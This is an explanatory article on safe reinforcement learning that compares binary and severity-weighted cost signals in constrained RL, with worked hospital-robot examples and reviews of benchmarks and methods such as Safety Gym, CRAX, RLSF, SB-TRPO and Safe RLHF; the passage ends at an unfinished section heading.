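# Severity-weighted constraints in safe reinforcement learning

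## Constrained reinforcement learning and its cost signals

Safe reinforcement learning trains a system to do a task well while keeping the harm it causes under a limit. Designers usually give the system two signals, a reward for progress on the task and a cost for doing damage. Very often the cost is 1 when something goes wrong and 0 otherwise. A severity-weighted constraint instead uses a cost that increases with the severity of the harm, so knocking a patient over receives a higher cost than scratching a door. Whether this helps depends on how the training algorithm uses the cost.

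In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. The agent might be a robot that carries medicine and linen around a hospital. At each time step, it chooses an action according to its policy, a rule that is now usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. After each action it receives a reward, a number that the designer has tied to the task, such as making a delivery or moving a metre closer to the ward. An episode is one run from start to finish, here a single delivery round. Training runs many episodes, mostly in simulation, and adjusts the network towards actions that led to a higher total reward.

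### The constrained problem

Nothing in a reward for deliveries makes the robot slow down near a trolley. The designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for every collision, but she would have to guess its size before training. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed in 2019 that the field keep task and safety apart instead, and that it adopt as its standard the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action taken in it. "Constrained" means that the environment produces a cost c as well as a reward r at every step, and that the designer sets a ceiling on the cost:

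maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_r(π) is its average total reward per episode, J_c(π) is its average total cost per episode, and d is the cost budget. A CMDP can have several costs, c₁ to c_k, with budgets d₁ to d_k, and the policy must then stay within every budget.

The definition allows costs other than 0 and 1. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lets the cost take any value between 0 and 1 in its general formulation. It lists separately the case where the designer marks some situations as unsafe and the cost only records whether the agent is in one of them. If the designer simply adds up these binary costs, J_c is the average number of time steps per episode that the agent spends in violation, and the budget limits that number. The total of a graded cost, which can differ between violations, has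 no such direct meaning until someone defines what one unit represents.

The budget also limits an average over episodes. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the cost is binary and d is 25. A policy that spends 25 steps of every episode in violation meets the budget exactly. So does a policy that has no violations in 39 out of 40 episodes and spends the whole of the fortieth in violation. Wachi and colleagues describe stricter constraints that cap the probability of ever entering an unsafe situation, that hold at every step, or that hold with probability 1, and Ray and colleagues mention limits on the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of episodes. But the expected-cost constraint is among the most popular, and the benchmarks below all use it.

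### The multiplier as a price

Most algorithms for this problem descend from an old idea in optimisation, the method of Lagrange multipliers. It folds the constraint into the objective:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The term in brackets is the excess cost, the amount by which the policy overshoots its budget, and λ is the multiplier. Training looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible while λ moves to make it as small as possible. In practice that comes down to a loop:

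1. The agent runs a batch of episodes under its current policy, and the algorithm records the average reward and the average cost.
2. Holding λ still, the algorithm changes the policy so as to raise J_r − λJ_c. The budget d drops out of this step, since λd is the same for every policy.
3. The algorithm then changes λ by a small step size times the excess cost, and never lets it fall below zero.

Suppose the step size is 0.01 and the budget is 25. If the robot's average cost is 60, it is 35 over budget and λ rises by 0.35. If the average cost later drops to 20, λ falls by 0.05. λ therefore rises while the robot is over budget and falls while it is under. When the process settles, either the average cost equals the budget or λ is zero because the robot stays within its limit without a penalty.

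Step 2 is ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified reward, r − λc. Wachi and colleagues say the formulation is popular partly because expected totals are additive, so any algorithm that can maximise a reward can be applied to the combined one.

The multiplier λ sets how much reward an action must earn per unit of cost for training to reinforce it. Suppose a shortcut past the nurses' station gains the robot 3 units of reward and adds 4 units of cost. At λ = 0.5 the shortcut is worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so training reinforces it, but at λ = 1 it is worth 3 − 1 × 4 = −1, so training steers the policy away from it. The training loop adjusts λ to find a value at which the agent incurs no more than d units of cost.

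λ scales every unit of cost equally. If a scuffed wall and a broken wrist both cost 1, doubling λ doubles the penalty for both, and the robot still has no incentive to scuff the wall rather than break the wrist. Multiplying every cost and the budget by ten leaves the best policy unchanged and shrinks λ to a tenth, so only the ratios between costs, and between the costs and the budget, matter. The ratio of the wrist's cost to the wall's is the number of scuffs the robot will accept to avoid one injury. A binary cost fixes this ratio at one, while a graded cost lets the designer choose it. She may choose badly, which is part of why critics say that constraints only move the specification problem somewhere else.

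Ray and colleagues tested this loop on 18 simulated tasks by adding it to a standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and comparing the result with plain PPO, which ignored costs. The constrained version overshot its budget by only 2.6% as much as the unconstrained one did, but earned 24% of the reward. *CRAX*, a newer benchmark by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), provides a more direct test of the moving multiplier, because one of its baselines subtracts costs from the reward at a fixed rate. That baseline stayed within budget in half of the combinations of task and difficulty level. PPO with a moving multiplier did so in 96%, although it seldom earned the highest reward. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues also trained PPO with a moving multiplier at budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the budget from the default of 25 to 15 lost substantially more reward than raising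 it to 35 gained, because the agent first makes the safety improvements that sacrifice the least reward, so each further cut sacrifices more.

A known weakness of the method is that λ reacts to costs the agent has already incurred, so it tends to overshoot, first too lenient and then too harsh. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, start λ at 0.001 and report that too large a step size makes training oscillate, while too small a step size slows convergence. Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* warns that the ordinary method can become unstable and inefficient with several constraints at once, which is a problem for anyone who wants a separate limit for each kind of harm.

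### What Safety Gym made standard

Ray and colleagues published their proposal with Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box across a cluttered floor. Much of the later practice comes from choices they made there, some explicit and some just defaults in the code.

Safety Gym has five kinds of things to avoid. Hazards are circles marked on the floor that the robot must not enter. Vases are fragile blocks that it must not touch or move, pillars are rigid obstacles, and gremlins are moving objects. Buttons count as unsafe when the robot presses the wrong one. At every time step, the environment returns a separate cost for each kind that carries a constraint. It also returns an aggregate cost, which the user can set to either the sum of the separate costs or an indicator of whether any of them is above zero. By default, each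 separate cost is 1 if the robot has done the unsafe thing and 0 if it has not.

A user of the software could set separate limits for vases and gremlins or rewrite the cost functions, but the experiments used almost none of this flexibility. Ray and colleagues used the aggregate indicator, which is 1 for an unsafe interaction "regardless of source", and set a single limit on its total of 25 per 1,000-step episode, or 2.5% of steps. In the button tasks, pressing the wrong button therefore adds 1 to the total, as does running into a gremlin, and doing both in the same step still adds only 1.

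The binary indicator does capture duration, which people might call a form of severity, because the environment issues a cost at every time step in violation rather than once per accident. A robot that takes 40 steps to cross a hazard accumulates a cost of 40, while one that clips a vase and moves on may accumulate a cost of 1. That ratio comes from the length of a time step and the size of the hazard, not from a judgment that crossing a painted circle is forty times as bad as hitting a vase.

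The rooms also contain objects that the robot can hit without penalty. The one vase in the easier of the two constrained goal tasks is such an object, as is the one pillar in the corresponding box-pushing task. In effect, these objects have a severity weight of zero.

Ray and colleagues justify one of their safety measures, the average cost per step over all of training, partly by arguing that equal sums of cost typically correspond to equal amounts of risk. This is hard to dispute within Safety Gym, where the hazards are geometric shapes that can't hurt anyone. It is a much stronger assumption in a hospital corridor, where one kind of contact scratches the paint and another seriously injures someone.

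### What later benchmarks changed

Safety-Gymnasium, which Ji and colleagues built as a successor, kept most of this, including the hazards, vases, pillars and gremlins and the cost limit of 25. Its documentation still includes the vase that does not count toward the cost. The paper's formal definition allows any number of real-valued costs, each with its own threshold, but the cost functions written out for the robotic-hand tasks are indicators. In one task, a finger joint that can bend 20 degrees either way has to stay within 10, and the cost is 1 whether the joint is at 11 degrees or 20. In another, the cost is 1 if any of three joints is out of range, so it is the same for one joint as for all three.

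Tomilin and colleagues built CRAX mainly for speed, and it runs on graphics processors. Its costs are more mixed, taking different forms from task to task. In the table, β, w, c and δ are constants, x is the distance to the centre of a hazard and r is the hazard's radius.

| CRAX task | What the agent must avoid | Cost at each time step | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | putting certain feet on the floor | β for each such foot | binary for each foot |
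| Reach | moving an arm through hazards | β for each hazard touched | binary for each hazard |
| Velocity (default) | going faster than a limit | w while over the limit | binary |
| Height | rising above a low ceiling | w · (height above the ceiling) / δ | graded |
| Goal and Push, round hazards | entering the hazard | c · (1 − x/r) inside, 0 outside | graded |
| Pathway | stepping in hazards, or falling | β · (1 − x/r)² inside, plus a fixed charge for a fall | graded, with a flat charge added |

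The Pathway formula assigns steeply higher costs to steps nearer the centre of a zone. A foot that lands a tenth of the way in from the edge incurs a cost of 0.01β, a foot halfway in incurs 0.25β, and a foot at the centre incurs the full β. Tomilin and colleagues say they want grazing a zone to cost less than landing in it. A fall is a different kind of event, but it adds a fixed cost to the same total, so the size of that constant relative to β determines how heavily a fall counts compared with a misplaced step.

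Elsewhere the grading looks less deliberate. The hardest version of the Goal task mixes round hazards with square ones, and the square ones impose the same cost anywhere inside them. Two robots equally deep in a hazard can therefore incur different costs because of the hazard's shape.

Tomilin and colleagues also keep 25 as the default budget for every task, but how much violation this permits depends on the cost signal. With an indicator cost of 1, it allows 25 steps in violation. With a round hazard and c = 1, it allows 25 steps at the very centre, 50 steps halfway in, or 250 steps just inside the edge. A designer who replaces a binary cost with a graded one but keeps d the same therefore also changes how much violation she permits, probably allowing more. Anyone comparing the two kinds of cost has to account for this change before attributing any effect to the grading.

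### Three meanings of "graded"

These formulas use "cost" for different quantities. A cost can vary with the kind of harm. The hospital robot may scuff a wall, spill a tray of medicine or injure a patient, and each harm gets its own severity weight. Because these harms have no common unit, someone has to judge how much worse one is than another, and physical measurements give little guidance.

A cost can also vary with the depth of a violation, meaning how far past a limit the agent has gone. In a corridor with a limit of one metre per second, moving at two metres per second is a deeper violation than moving at 1.1. Depth is easier to handle because the sensor reading already comes with a scale, but the designer still has to choose how the cost grows with depth. When the agent goes twice as far over the limit, a linear cost doubles, while a quadratic cost, as in Pathway, quadruples.

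Finally, a proximity cost rises as the agent gets near a violation that has not happened, such as when a robot comes within half a metre of a patient. It may be very useful because it warns the learner before a collision, but it measures danger. A robot that passes close to a hundred patients without touching any of them accumulates a large proximity cost and harms nobody. Unlike kind and depth, proximity is not a form of severity, and a result obtained with one of the three does not automatically carry over to the others. The labels used in the literature can also be misleading. Tomilin and colleagues call their cost for round hazards a proximity cost, but it is zero outside the hazard and grows towards the centre, so it measures depth.

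The designer of the hospital robot therefore has three broad ways to set up the constraint. She can count violations, assigning a cost of 1 to each unsafe step regardless of severity, and set one budget for the count. She can weight violations by scoring every kind and degree of harm on a single severity scale, and set one budget for the weighted total. Or she can give each kind of harm its own cost, budget and multiplier, so that fewer scuffed walls can't offset an injury.

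## The case for counting violations with binary costs

Counting violations is the simplest of the three options, and a small example shows its merits and its main weakness. Suppose the hospital robot can take three routes from the pharmacy to the ward, and each contact lasts one time step.

| Route | Reward per round | Wall scuffs per round | Patients knocked over per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 10 | 0 | 0.02 |
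| Service corridor | 8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Long way round | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The main corridor is the quickest route, but the robot knocks a patient over there once in 50 rounds. The service corridor is narrow, and the robot scuffs the wall every second round. The long way round is slow but harmless.

### A number that an inspector can check

With a binary cost, a budget of 0.1 means no more than one contact in ten rounds on average. An inspector can check that from a log of contacts without knowing anything about the robot's training. A weighted total is harder to interpret. If a scuff has a weight of 1 and an injury a weight of 100, a total of 100 could mean a hundred scuffs or one injured patient. The inspector has to look up the weights and accept them before she can interpret the total.

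Ray and colleagues relied on this property when they chose the average cost per step as a measure of safety during training, arguing that a lower rate means "fewer unsafe things happened". They acknowledge that a run that alternates between safe and reckless behaviour can have the same rate as a steady one. Safety Gym's cost is also added at every step in violation, so counting accidents requires a cost that the environment assigns only once, at the moment of contact.

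They also argue for constraints because it is hard to work out a penalty from a safety target. Suppose the hospital will tolerate one injury in 1,000 rounds. The designer has no formula she can check before training that converts this into the right number of reward points to subtract per injury. If she subtracts too little, the robot learns to barge through, and if she subtracts too much, it may fail to learn anything. With a constraint, she sets the target as d and the algorithm finds the penalty λ.

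Ray and colleagues aimed this argument at penalties inside the reward. It only partly applies to severity weights, which are also trade-off parameters. When no cost is negative, harms can't offset one another. So if an injury has weight w and the average weighted total per round stays within d, the average number of injuries per round can't exceed d/w. With w = 100 and d = 0.5, the limit is one injury in 200 rounds, and the designer knows this before training starts. She doesn't know how the robot will divide its budget between scuffs and injuries, but she wouldn't know that with a count either, and a limit of 0.1 violations per round allows up to one injury in ten rounds.

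Ray and colleagues also point out that a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, past which a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. They therefore prefer constraints to methods that trade off several objectives, which have no standard equivalent of the threshold d. A binary cost applies the same idea to each time step. If the corridor's speed limit is one metre per second, a robot moving at 0.8 is not usefully safer than one moving at 0.9, and both incur a cost of 0. This is a good reason to assign no cost to speeds under the limit, but a much weaker reason to assign the same cost to every speed above it, because a graded cost can also be zero up to the limit and rise from there.

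### Labels that people can give

For many tasks, nobody can write code that defines what counts as a violation. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) propose learning this from yes-or-no judgments, a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). They argue that people find it more natural to call a behaviour safe or unsafe than to give it a number, and they cite Christiano et al. (2017) for the claim that numerical feedback is less consistent.

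RLSF alternates between collecting labels and training the policy. An evaluator watches a whole episode, then marks each segment as unsafe if the agent did anything unsafe in it, however briefly. Chirra and colleagues rejected looser rules, such as judging a segment by its number of unsafe moments, because they expected evaluators to apply them less consistently.

The labels cover segments, but the training algorithm needs a cost for every step. RLSF copies each segment's label onto every step in it and trains a network to predict these labels. This avoids multiplying the probabilities that each step is safe, a product that approaches zero over a long segment and makes training unstable. Unsafe steps always receive the label "unsafe", while safe steps receive a mixture of labels, depending on the other steps in their segments. The learned cost is then 1 wherever "unsafe" is the more common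 label.

Learning binary costs from segment labels produces false alarms. If the robot passes a certain doorway in 60 unsafe segments and 40 safe ones, the doorway gets a cost of 1 even if nothing ever goes wrong there. But these errors only overestimate the cost. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with labels covering every situation, a policy that meets the budget on the learned cost also meets it on the true cost.

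On seven of 11 benchmark tasks, RLSF reached at least about 80% of the performance of the best run of PPO with a moving multiplier and access to the true cost. It did worst on a box-pushing task, where it earned 2.68 and PPO earned 6.00. To save the evaluator's time, RLSF shows the evaluator only episodes that contain enough unfamiliar situations. With about 1,950 queries, this worked better than random or uncertainty-based selection with 2,000. A cost function learned with a simple robot also transferred to a four-legged one, which earned 2.00 on one task and 1.20 on another, compared with 2.69 and 1.45 with the true cost, and committed somewhat fewer violations.

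However, a script, not a person, generated the feedback in these experiments from the true cost function. The results therefore show that correct yes-or-no labels are enough to train on, but not whether people give them consistently. In the driving tasks and the tasks with small obstacles, the script also labelled every step, which would be very tedious for a human evaluator.

### Severity drops out at a zero budget

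If the designer sets the budget to zero, severity weights don't affect which policies she permits. To prove this, let C be the total cost of an episode, so that J_c(π) is the average of C, and suppose the cost c_t at each step t is never negative.

1. The budget requires the average of C to be at most zero. Since C can't be negative, its average must be exactly zero.
2. Suppose C were sometimes positive. Then it would exceed some amount ε > 0 with some probability p > 0, and its average would be at least εp, which is more than zero. So C is zero with probability 1.
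3. C is a sum of costs, none of them negative, so it can only be zero if every c_t is zero. The policy therefore has no chance of ever incurring a positive cost.
4. In the other direction, a policy that never incurs a positive cost has an average of zero and meets the budget.

The permitted policies are therefore exactly those for which

P(c_t > 0 for some t) = 0

This condition depends only on where the cost is positive, not on its size. If the designer replaces every positive cost with 1, the same policies remain permitted. The reward hasn't changed, so the best of those policies is also the same. In the hospital example, a zero budget permits only the longer route, whether an injury has a cost of 1 or 100. Severity weights can change the optimum only if the designer tolerates some violation.

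She still has to decide which events get a positive cost. If she gives wall scuffs a cost of zero, the service corridor becomes available and the robot earns 8 instead of 5. If she adds a proximity cost, the robot is no longer allowed to pass near a patient. With a zero budget, she therefore has to decide which harms must never happen instead of how bad each harm is. That decision is probably easier for a broken wrist than for a scuffed wall. The proof also fails if costs can be negative, because very safe behaviour could then offset harm.

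Zero cost must also be achievable, because severity matters again when some harm is unavoidable. Suppose builders close the long way round. With a binary cost, the lowest achievable average is then 0.02, in the main corridor, where the robot injures patients. With an injury weight of 100, the main corridor's average cost is 2, and the lowest achievable average is 0.5, in the service corridor.

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) base a training method on this relation between zero average cost and never entering an unsafe state. They accept positive budgets for quantities such as battery use and wear, but argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable and that setting a positive limit confuses the problem statement with a tunable setting. To test whether a positive limit helps, they ran ten existing methods with a limit of 15 instead of 0. On the easier tasks, the agents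 became much less safe and earned little extra reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety clearly declined.

The ordinary multiplier λ is poorly suited to a zero budget because it falls only when cost is under budget, and cost can't be below zero, so λ can never fall. If it starts too low, the agent may stay unsafe, and if it gets too high, the agent stays overly cautious. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an older alternative, searches for a zero-cost policy close to the current one, and when it finds none, it ignores the reward and only reduces cost. SB-TRPO has a weaker requirement for each update. It calculates the largest cost reduction that a small policy change can achieve, requires a fixed share of that reduction (75% in the main experiments), and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. For problems with finitely many states, Wagner and colleagues prove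 that an idealised version converges to zero cost, or to the lowest achievable cost if zero is out of reach.

Although SB-TRPO is designed for zero violations, the share of its episodes without any violation was at least 98% on three easier Safety-Gymnasium tasks but only 66% to 79% on four harder ones. On the task where SB-TRPO scored lowest, a goal task with a car-like robot, PPO with a moving multiplier reached 45%. CPO reached 82%, but with a negative reward.

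### A classifier in place of a severity score

The same choice comes up in training chatbots, where the policy is a language model and an episode is one response to a prompt. Safe RLHF (Josef Dai and colleagues, 2024) trains one network to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm, and limits the average harm score. The cost model learns from comparisons, in which annotators pick the more harmful of two responses, and from safe/unsafe labels. A score above zero counts as unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) drops the comparisons and keeps only the labels.

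They argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Five responses provide five labels but ten pairs to compare, and the imbalance grows with the number of responses. Even when both responses in a pair are harmless, the ranking pushes up the score of the slightly worse one. In their worked example, the safest response has a score of −0.9, and about five responses are enough to push another safe response to 0.1, above the zero threshold for unsafe responses. But the example holds the safest response's score fixed. If training can lower that score as well, it can satisfy the ranking while keeping both scores below zero, so the example shows only that the failure is possible.

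Pandit and colleagues' empirical complaint is more convincing. They found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words. When a novelist asks how a character might pick a lock and the response is to call a locksmith, the cost model scores the response 0.80 and classes it as unsafe, while their classifier scores it 0.05. They also trained their classifier on Safe RLHF's training data and compared the two models on the same 1,000 test examples. The cost model caught all 534 unsafe responses but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. The classifier missed 8 unsafe responses and flagged 22 safe ones.

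The classifier outputs an estimated probability that the response is unsafe. A response that is almost certainly slightly harmful can therefore get a higher cost than one that may be catastrophic.

Pandit and colleagues also replace the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. Training maximises

J_r(π) − λ · max(J_c(π) − d, 0)

so the penalty applies only when the average cost is over budget, and the policy gains nothing by going further under. If the reward never exceeds R_max, they prove that a λ of at least R_max/ε keeps the best policy's average cost within ε of the budget. Their proof assumes that the policy they compare it with has a non-negative average reward. If rewards can go as low as −R_max, the same argument needs a λ twice as large. The guarantee covers the average over responses and not each response, so despite the word "certifiable", some individual responses can still be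 harmful.

In theory, this provides a way to derive the penalty from a safety target, which Ray and colleagues said designers lack. Pandit and colleagues didn't use it. They chose λ by trying several values, the same trial and error that Ray and colleagues complained about. When they let λ vary between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, stayed unsafe. When they fixed λ at 30, every response in the test fell on the safe side, but many became much less helpful.

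To separate the effects of the two changes, Pandit and colleagues trained a model with each combination and had people judge the responses.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | moving multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | fixed | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Safe/unsafe classifier | moving multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| Safe/unsafe classifier | fixed | 93.6% | 90.3% |

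The classifier alone raised the share of safe responses by 11.3 percentage points and the fixed penalty alone raised it by 6.3, while the two together raised it by 29.6. Binary labels don't account for all of the classifier's gain, because Pandit and colleagues trained it on 2,500 examples they had selected partly to include harmless responses with alarming words, and drew the test prompts from the same collection.

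The margins were smaller when people compared responses side by side on 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, the new model won 59% of the comparisons with Safe RLHF on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness. Against two other methods, its win rates ranged from 51% to 60%. The abstract's figure of "approximately 60%" for both qualities is therefore the top of the range. Pandit and colleagues list the binary labels as a limitation because such labels leave out degrees of harm, and they suggest severity scales as future work.

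### Rare severe harms and frequent mild ones

Counting violations causes trouble once the budget is above zero. In the three-route example, with a binary cost and a budget of 0.1, the main corridor (cost 0.02) is within budget and the service corridor (cost 0.5) is not. Because the main corridor also has the highest reward, the best policy is to use it every time and knock a patient over once in 50 rounds. By the count, this is 25 times safer than scuffing a wall every second round. Tightening the budget to 0.02 doesn't change this policy. With an injury weight of 100 and a budget of 0.5, the best policy is to use the service corridor every time, which injures nobody.

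Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that cumulative cost in general treats infrequent severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. They propose measuring severity by how long a violation lasts. To calculate their metric, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length, then average the highest value from each batch of episodes. They do this separately for each third of training and include only the worst tenth of batches in each average.

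Eckel and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that circle a forbidden zone and incur similar total costs. One stays inside for up to 8 steps in a row and the other for no more than 3. In a 50-step episode, their scores would be 0.16 (8/50) and 0.06 (3/50). The second agent repeatedly enters and leaves the zone, which the researchers consider less harmful and more useful for learning where the boundary is.

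The metric does detect differences that a count misses. On the hardest level of Circle2D, a small test environment built around such a zone, two algorithms had the same cost rate over training, 0.11. In the final third of training, one had an EMCC of 0.20 and the other 0.50, so the second made much longer incursions. These figures are averages over only three training runs.

But every unsafe step still costs 1, so the metric doesn't measure how bad any step is. EMCC also clearly failed on Circle2D. On the three levels where agents can enter the zone, TRPO with a moving multiplier learned to drive straight through it. Its final policy had an average cost of about 9 against a limit of 5, yet it had the lowest EMCC of the five algorithms in the last third of training, between 0.18 and 0.22. The score was low because the path through the zone was short, and nine steps out of 50 is 0.18. On the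 two hardest levels, an algorithm whose final policy had no violations scored 0.57 and 0.56 over the same period, because it was still exploring the zone while it trained. Eckel and colleagues noticed the problem and recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve, which shows that the TRPO agent had settled on an unsafe route.

Duration is a reasonable measure of severity for harm that builds up over time, such as when the robot blocks a fire exit or parks too close to a heater, but a poor one for collisions, where most of the damage happens on impact. A robot that leans gently against a bed for 40 steps scores far worse than one that breaks a patient's wrist in a single step. A robot can also improve its score by speeding through a forbidden zone to spend fewer steps inside, even though a fast collision is usually worse than a slow one.

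## The case for weighting violations by severity on one scale

A designer who thinks a broken wrist is worse than a long, gentle lean against a bed can put that judgment into the cost directly. She gives each type of harm a severity weight and adds up the weighted harms at every time step:

c = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_k x_k

Here x_i is 1 if harm i happens at that step and 0 otherwise, and w_i is the harm's severity weight. If N_i(π) is the average number of times per episode that policy π causes harm i, the constraint becomes

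w₁N₁(π) + w₂N₂(π) + … + w_k N_k(π) ≤ d

When a harm comes in degrees, x_i can be a measurement, such as the length of a scratch. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for vision-based agents, has several costs like this. In one task the cost is the health the agent loses at each step, and in another it is the number of neutral characters the agent kills. A third task, collecting weapons under a weight limit, has two versions. In the graded version, the cost is proportional to the excess weight and is reduced by 90% at steps where the agent picks nothing up. In the other version, the cost is 10 for any excess, so an agent over the limit by a pistol (weight 0.05) gets the same cost as one over by the heaviest gun (weight 6).

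### Exchange rates between harms

Training with a multiplier maximises r − λc, so each harm of type i takes λw_i off the reward. Suppose two actions earn the same reward, but one causes a single harm of type i and the other causes n harms of type j. The agent is indifferent between them when

λw_i = n · λw_j, which gives n = w_i / w_j

A positive multiplier λ scales all violation penalties equally, so its size doesn't change how the robot trades one violation against another. If an injury has a weight of 50 and a scuff a weight of 1, the robot will accept up to 50 scuffs to avoid one injury, whether λ is 0.01 or 1,000. If λ is 0, the weights have no effect.

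The main argument for severity weights is that every cost function covering several harms implies an exchange rate between them, and it is better to choose that rate deliberately. A binary cost weights all violations equally, so a designer who uses one for a robot treats one injury as equal to one scuff, which she would probably never write down as a policy.

Supporters also claim that weights make the objective easier to understand. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, argues that distinct penalties for different levels of collision severity improve interpretability. The weights themselves are easier to interpret, since a nurse who knows no machine learning can dispute whether one injury is as bad as 50 scuffs. The total is harder to interpret because an inspector can't convert it back into injuries and scuffs.

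Someone still has to check the relative weights. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for reward functions that combine progress, collisions, fuel, passenger comfort and other aspects of driving into one number. One check is to find the function's indifference point between two outcomes, work out how much risk it implies, and compare that with the risk people accept. Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on driving, and most of the reward functions, and often all of them, failed the tests in the first three checks, which include this one. Choosing severity weights for constraints poses the same problem of assigning numbers to unlike things, although these results are for rewards.

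### Scale and units

Only the ratios between the weights and the budget matter, so Wachi and colleagues lose no generality by keeping costs between 0 and 1. For the same reason, the designer can set the weight of a scuff to 1 and measure the other weights and the budget in scuffs. With two harms, that leaves two numbers to choose, the injury weight and the budget d.

The scale does affect training, though. Suppose she multiplies every cost and the budget by 10 but leaves the step size for λ alone. The excess cost is now ten times as large, so each update moves λ ten times as far, and λ multiplies costs that are also ten times as large. The penalty for a scuff therefore changes 100 times as fast as before. This change of units can make a previously stable training run oscillate.

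Units matter even more when the costs are physical measurements. If a designer adds centimetres of scratch to metres per second of excess speed, the scratches may dominate the total, and measuring them in millimetres would give them ten times the weight. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) addresses this problem in a controller that has to catch a tumbling object and stop its spin. With each violation, the agent risks losing all its later reward, with a probability proportional to the violation's severity. To compare violations of different constraints, the method first divides each one by a scale estimated from the largest violations of that constraint, so that no constraint dominates just because its units produce larger numbers.

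The division replaces the accidental weights with others. The worst violations of every constraint now count as equally severe, unless the designer also gives the constraints different maximum probabilities. The scale also adapts as violations shrink, so a violation of a given size probably receives a heavier penalty late in training than at the start.

Occasionally the environment supplies a common unit of severity. In one of the test environments in *From Text to Trajectory* (2024), stepping on lava takes 3 health points from the agent and stepping on grass takes 2, so two steps on lava are as bad as three on grass. A hospital has no built-in score like this, so the designer has to set the weights by hand or derive them from people's judgments.

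### Three routes under one budget

Take the hospital robot's three routes again, now with different rewards and risks and at most one harm per round.

| Route | Reward per round | Chance of a scuff | Chance of an injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the service corridor | 10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B, the main corridor | 12 | 0 | 0.05 |
| C, the long way round | 6 | 0 | 0 |

With binary costs and a budget of 0.1, the best policy is again to take the main corridor, B, every time, which has a cost of only 0.05 per round. The robot injures five patients in every 100 rounds.

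If a scuff instead has a weight of 1 and an injury a weight of 50, B's average cost rises to 50 × 0.05 = 2.5, while A's remains at 0.20. Both exceed the budget of 0.1, so the robot has to mix them with C. Compared with C, route A earns 4 more reward for 0.2 units of cost, or 20 per unit. Route B earns 6 more for 2.5 units, or 2.4 per unit. The robot therefore uses its whole budget on A, taking A on half its rounds and C on the other half. This gives an average reward of 8, with ten scuffs per 100 rounds and no injuries.

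This comparison slightly favors the weights, because the reward also fell from 12 to 8, and any method can reduce harm by giving up reward. A fairer test holds the reward at 8. With binary costs, the designer can do this by cutting the budget to about 0.017. The robot then takes B on a third of its rounds and C on the rest, which causes 1.7 injuries and no scuffs per 100 rounds. The weighted cost gives the same reward with ten scuffs and no injuries. Tightening the binary budget further doesn't help much, because B earns 120 units of reward per unit of binary cost and A earns only 20. With binary costs and any budget above zero, the robot therefore uses B and never A.

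### Spare budget

The weighted cost does less well if the designer is more generous. Suppose she raises d to 0.5, perhaps because half a scuff per round seems tolerable. Route A costs only 0.2, so the robot can take it every time and still have 0.3 left over. Since B earns more than A, the best policy uses the remainder on B. If p is the share of rounds on B, the budget requires

0.2(1 − p) + 2.5p = 0.5, so p = 0.3 / 2.3 ≈ 0.13

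The robot takes A on 87% of its rounds and B on 13%. Its average reward is 10.26, and it injures about 0.65 patients per 100 rounds.

| Injury weight | Budget d | Best policy | Reward | Scuffs per 100 rounds | Injuries per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | always B | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 50% A, 50% C | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 87% A, 13% B | 10.26 | 17.4 | 0.65 |

A budget of 0.2 would have been enough for A on every round, with a reward of 10 and no injuries. Using the other 0.3 adds 0.26 to the reward per round and causes about two injuries every 300 rounds. The designer meant it as an allowance for scuffs, but on a single scale any budget the robot doesn't need for scuffs is available for injuries.

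Raising the injury weight w makes injuries rarer, but no finite weight eliminates them. With d = 0.5 and w above 10, the same calculation gives 30/(w − 4) injuries per 100 rounds, or about three in 10,000 rounds at w = 1,000. To avoid injuries altogether, she would have to know A's scuff rate in advance and set d no higher than that, or give injuries their own limit.

The reward that the robot will give up to avoid an injury also depends on the budget. With d = 0.1, one more unit of budget would earn 20 units of reward, so λ is 20 and an injury counts as a loss of 20 × 50 = 1,000 units of reward. With d = 0.5, moving a round from A to B earns 2 more units of reward and adds 2.3 to the cost, so λ is 2/2.3, or about 0.87, and an injury counts as a loss of only about 43, less than the reward for five rounds on route A. The weights make an injury equal to 50 scuffs in both cases, but the budget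 determines how much reward the robot will give up to avoid either, so an inspector who approves the 50-to-1 ratio has not approved a particular policy.

### Errors in a weight

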